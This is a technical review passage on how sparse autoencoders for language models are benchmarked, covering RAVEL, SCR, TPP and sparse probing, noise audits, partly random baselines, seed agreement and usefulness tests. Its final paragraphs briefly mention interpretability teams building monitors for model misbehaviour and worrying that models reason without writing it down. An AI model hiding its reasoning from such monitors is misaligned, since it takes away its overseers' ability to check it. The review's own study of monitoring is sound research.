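To make the model place Paris in Japan, the evaluator in RAVEL copies the values of some latents from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". A mask trained on 7,000 examples determines which latents to copy. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the country and one for preserving other facts. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first part and nearly 1 on the second, so only scores above about 0.5 indicate a useful edit.

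Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier. The evaluator trains it to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. The evaluator then sets the $N$ latents most associated with gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set of biographies:

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

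Here $A$ is accuracy, and the unbiased classifier was trained to predict profession on balanced data. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 74%, and the unbiased classifier reaches 95%, SCR is 14/35 = 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies a similar idea to several classes, such as five professions. Let $D_{ij}$ be the drop in the accuracy of the classifier for class $j$ when the evaluator removes the $N$ latents most relevant to class $i$. The score is

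$$\mathrm{TPP} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}.$$

If removing a profession's latents costs its own classifier 20 percentage points and the others 2, TPP is 0.18. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but its text treats a higher score as better.)

Most of these tests use labels, which describe the text rather than the network's features. People have labelled only a few concepts, so the tests involve a small share of the latents.

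On Gemma-2-2B, *SAEBench* found that Matryoshka autoencoders with 40 to 200 active latents did best on five of the eight metrics, although TopK and BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better. The five were sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and a test for absorption, in which, for example, a latent for words starting with S fails to activate on some of them because more specific latents activate instead. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared, so a ranking can fail to transfer even between two real language models. *SAEBench* plausibly attributes the change to the smaller model handling the tested concepts less well.

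### Repeating the same test

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited these metrics, starting with their noise. He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, which had about 65,000 latents and came from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random choices within the test changed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the five scores, two autoencoders that have each been through the test once must differ by at least

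$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference is significant at the 5% level. The factor $\sqrt 2$ is there because both scores are noisy, and $t_{0.025,4} \approx 2.78$ allows for the small number of runs.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
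| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, original tasks, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With ten latents removed, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the score itself. The version of sparse probing with 113 tasks is much more precise. BeFOND led Matryoshka on those tasks by 1.5 percentage points, nearly four times the smallest reliable difference, so noise in the test probably doesn't explain the lead.

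Training also adds noise to the scores. Chanin trained four similar variants of the Matryoshka design on Gemma-2-2B, with three seeds each, and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the choice of variant. That choice had a clear effect on only seven of the 34 scores. Four of the seven measured reconstruction or related properties. The other three were RAVEL, the 113-task probing score with one latent, and the same probing score with five latents.

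For nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard setting, each seed produced a different winner. Winners drawn at random would do this for about 13 of the 34 scores, so the count alone proves nothing. But anyone who had run one of these nine tests on a single seed would have found a winner that did not win on any other seed. Ranking the four variants by reconstruction error gave the same order with every seed, which is evidence against the explanation that the variants are equally good and no test should separate them.

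The scores also agreed with one another only when the autoencoders were very different. Their average rank correlation was 0.44 on two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders with different numbers of active latents, but 0.08 on the four similar variants. The lower figure is more worrying because most research on autoencoders compares similar variants.

### Training and known features

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this with one test on a real language model and another on artificial data.

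On Gemma-2-2B, he tracked the scores of the four autoencoders while they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. More training should make an autoencoder better, so a reliable score should rise. The scores for reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL all rose. After the first 100 million tokens, however, SCR and TPP fell for all four autoencoders when the test removed 50 or more latents. When it removed ten, SCR fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders, while TPP rose for all four.

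For the other check, he trained 35 autoencoders on the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He then built artificial versions of three tests. A probing task, for example, might involve detecting whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether features 17 and 1,098 both are. Because the true features were known, he could compute the rank correlation between each score and MCC, which measures the similarity between the latents and the true features. He could not test automated interpretation or RAVEL this way because they need real text.

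| Score | Correlation with MCC, artificial data | Change during training, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | rose |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | rose |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | fell for two of four |
| SCR, 100 latents removed | −0.15 | fell for all four |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | fell for all four |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | rose for all four |
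| TPP, 100 latents removed | 0.46 | fell for all four |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | fell for all four |

The probing, TPP and SCR figures use only the 4,096 most common features, which is as many as the dictionaries could hold. The probing figures are for single features.

Results on artificial and real data agree for sparse probing, and for SCR when it removes many latents, but they disagree for TPP. At its standard setting, TPP had no correlation with feature recovery on artificial data but improved with training on the real model. With 500 latents removed, it correlated with feature recovery on artificial data but got worse with training on the real model. The paper's summary that TPP gets worse as an autoencoder trains is therefore true only of the larger settings. TPP fails one of the two checks at every setting in the table, which is a good reason to distrust it but weaker evidence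 that artificial data can predict how a score behaves on a real model.

TPP also failed a control. Chanin repeated the test on rarer features that the dictionaries were too small to include. These features should not affect a good score, but TPP's correlation with MCC was higher for them than in the original test, at 0.42 with ten latents removed.

Chanin constructed an autoencoder whose latents were exactly the 4,096 most common features, yet at the standard setting it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. One possible reason is that the test always removes ten latents at this setting. In a perfect autoencoder, only one or two latents hold the unwanted feature, so removing the other eight or nine can only lower the score. An autoencoder that spreads the feature over ten latents would suit the test better. This would also explain why removing 500 latents penalises the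 better autoencoders.

Sparse probing did best, but it can identify a poor autoencoder more easily than it can choose between two good ones. With 16 latents, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost all of the trained autoencoders, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. It also tracked F1, which measures whether latents activate at the right times, less closely than it tracked MCC. With 16 latents, its correlation with F1 on single features was −0.22.

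Chanin then changed the artificial data. SCR's correlation with MCC at the standard setting was 0.90 when the features' strengths varied more, 0.30 when features were half as common, and −0.10 when they were 1.5 times as common. He considers this variation another reason to avoid SCR. But each figure comes from five autoencoders and one random seed, and correlations between unrelated rankings of five items average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation for sparse probing on single features varied just as much on the same data, from 0.00 to 1.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to the unusual way MCC depended on sparsity in that data set. He may be right, but a similar accident could have affected SCR. The perfect autoencoder and the training runs are better evidence against SCR.

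### What damaged autoencoders reveal

Chanin also deliberately damaged an autoencoder from Gemma-2-2B. In one copy he shuffled the decoder's directions, so that each latent activated on the same texts but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In another he replaced the weights with random numbers and kept the average number of active latents the same.

| Autoencoder | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Automated interpretation | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
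|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

Shuffling had no effect on sparse probing or automated interpretation, because both use only the encoder. They measure whether a latent detects a concept, so they would give the same score even if its decoder direction were meaningless. Random weights lowered both scores, though less than one might expect. Automated interpretation still scored 0.694 with random weights, which is about what a judge would get by always answering "no".

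SCR and TPP detected the shuffling, so they have some use for finding gross faults. Chanin recommends avoiding both, which would leave RAVEL as the only one of the five metrics still in use that depends on the decoder. RAVEL is also one of the two metrics that he could not check against known features.

### Autoencoders with partly random weights

Korznikov and colleagues used subtler damage. They trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B in the usual way, except that one component stayed random or nearly random:

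- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine which inputs activate a latent most, and only the activation threshold and the decoder learn.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If a score measures what an autoencoder has learned, a fully trained autoencoder should clearly beat all three. The paper's headline figures suggest it doesn't: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing (measured with RAVEL). The table gives the underlying results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, of which 160 are active on average.

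| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Automated interpretation | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The headline figures come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 for probing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 for editing. The paper's text does not specify which baseline scored 0.87 for interpretability, but the nearest result it gives is 0.88, for the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The frozen decoder's 0.55 for editing is barely better than an edit that does nothing, and the soft-frozen decoder trailed the autoencoder on probing by six points with one latent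 and almost 13 with five.

Saying that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders also overstates the statistical results. Across two designs, three layers and all the baselines, the fully trained autoencoder explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and was significantly better in 21 for probing with one latent and 20 for editing. Each comparison had only three seeds, so some real differences probably went undetected. In one later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 for editing, so a baseline could match them with a low score.

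Still, the gaps are small for such drastic restrictions. Chanin's shuffled directions partly explain why. Probing and automated interpretation don't use the decoder, so freezing or soft-freezing it doesn't directly restrict what they measure. The frozen encoder is a fairer test for them, and it did worse. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, in a version of the test where guessing scores 0.5.

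### How random is a direction that can move a little?

The editing result depends mainly on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters whether that decoder's directions are close to random. Korznikov and colleagues argue that they are, because in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, the probability that any of 73,728 random starting points has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 1 in $10^{315}$. They conclude that the decoder almost certainly can't align with real features, and that its good scores come from efficient use of nearly random directions.

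The calculation is right, but it only rules out a close match. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $t$ a feature's direction, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The latent can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t,$$

which also has length 1, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine similarity is 0.8 with its starting point, as the rule requires, and 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so nearly every starting point is close to a right angle with nearly every feature. Any latent could therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature, some thirty times the typical chance value.

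Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits, which help test this objection. The table adds the fully frozen decoder and, for each limit, the highest similarity it allows with a feature at right angles. The directions of this frozen decoder are completely random, while those of the frozen decoder in the previous table were drawn to match the spread of the real activations.

| Lowest similarity with random start | Highest possible similarity with feature | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
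|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that editing scores barely fall as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95. But editing scores and variance explained both drop sharply when the directions can't move at all. Most of the performance on these two measures therefore seems to come from the small learned part of each direction, so the soft-frozen decoder is not a random baseline for them. Probing scores show no such pattern, as expected, because probing doesn't use the decoder.

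The objection weakens the claim that trained autoencoders might have learned nothing, but not the criticism of the scores. Autoencoders whose directions could match a feature perfectly scored about the same on RAVEL as ones whose directions could reach a match of about 0.6 at best, so a good RAVEL score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right directions. The same paper describes its results as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, which seems the right reading.

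### Autoencoders for an untrained language model

An experiment in *SAEBench* looks like a counterexample. It compares TopK autoencoders trained on a layer of the language model Pythia-1B with others trained on a copy of the model with random weights. The autoencoders for the trained model scored much higher on most of the metrics tested, especially sparse probing and SCR, and slightly higher on automated interpretation.

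This experiment randomised the language model, while Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder. It shows that the scores depend on whether a network has learned anything. It can't show how much of what the network learned the autoencoder captures, because a classifier applied to the activations without an autoencoder was also more accurate for the trained model (94%) than for the randomised one (84%). Both results can be true, because much of an autoencoder's score may come from the activations it receives, which would be the same for a good autoencoder and a bad one.

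The untrained model scored higher on TPP. *SAEBench* warns against treating this as a fault of the metric, because the classifiers started with different accuracies, but Chanin's audit makes that explanation less convincing.

### Do two runs find the same features?

If language models have a definite list of features and autoencoders find it, two training runs should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched the latents of two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

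Only 30% of the latents were shared for an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M. Longer training raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered it. Autoencoders with the older penalty on the size of the latents shared more latents than TopK ones did. This fits poorly with the results on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, where TopK recovered the features best.

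Two runs can have low agreement even if all their latents are correct. If a model has 400,000 features and each run finds a random 131,000 of them, two runs would share only about a third of their latents. Some unshared latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the latent matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

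Paulo and Belrose's results from nine runs on Pythia-160M make this innocent explanation less likely to be complete. If each latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other eight runs, only $0.58^8$, or about 1%, would be expected to appear in none of them. About 35% of latents appeared in only one run. Some of these could be rare features that few runs learn, since the rarest latents were the least likely to recur. Others may result from the random starting weights. Latents found in more runs had better descriptions on average, so agreement between runs is some evidence of quality.

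Even high agreement between runs would not show that the features are the true ones, since runs can agree on the same mistake, as with Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking for image models. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses.

### Judging by usefulness

If an autoencoder only has to be useful, researchers can test whether it improves something they already do. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on classifiers that detect a concept from a language model's activations. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B. They collected 113 tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines, and these tasks were later used for the 113-task probing score.

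Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who, for each task, picks whichever of several methods does best on validation data and then applies it to new test data. They compared the results with and without autoencoder latents among the options. This prevents the common mistake of trying many autoencoders, reporting the one that happens to do best on the test data, and crediting it with an advantage.

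With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose the latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected the latents to help more when data were poor, because a few meaningful latents should be easier to learn from than thousands of coordinates. But the latents did not improve average performance with few examples or unbalanced classes. Ordinary logistic regression did at least as well as the latents with wrong labels, and better on average when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

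This is strong evidence against one practical use of those autoencoders, but weaker evidence about whether their latents match real features. Supervised probes also beat the latents on SynthSAEBench, where the features were real by construction. With enough labels, a classifier can find a feature's direction by itself, so even a perfect dictionary would add little. This explanation works less well for the results with few labels, where a good dictionary should have helped. All these tasks also involve concepts that people already knew to look for, while many researchers want autoencoders to reveal unexpected ones. Kantamneni and colleagues say that autoencoders may still be useful for other tasks.

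Two of the largest interpretability teams have since moved towards judging their work by its usefulness. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but now focuses more on safety work that should be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour and the worry that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Neither of these reasons depends on whether sparse autoencoders find true features, so the change is not a judgement on sparse autoencoders.

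Some of this work is easier to test for usefulness than for truth. A team that builds a monitor for misbehaviour can compare the monitor's alarms with what the model went on to do. An investigation is harder to check because it often depends on what the model was "thinking" (Lindsey's word) when it acted, and researchers have no separate record of that to compare with their explanation.
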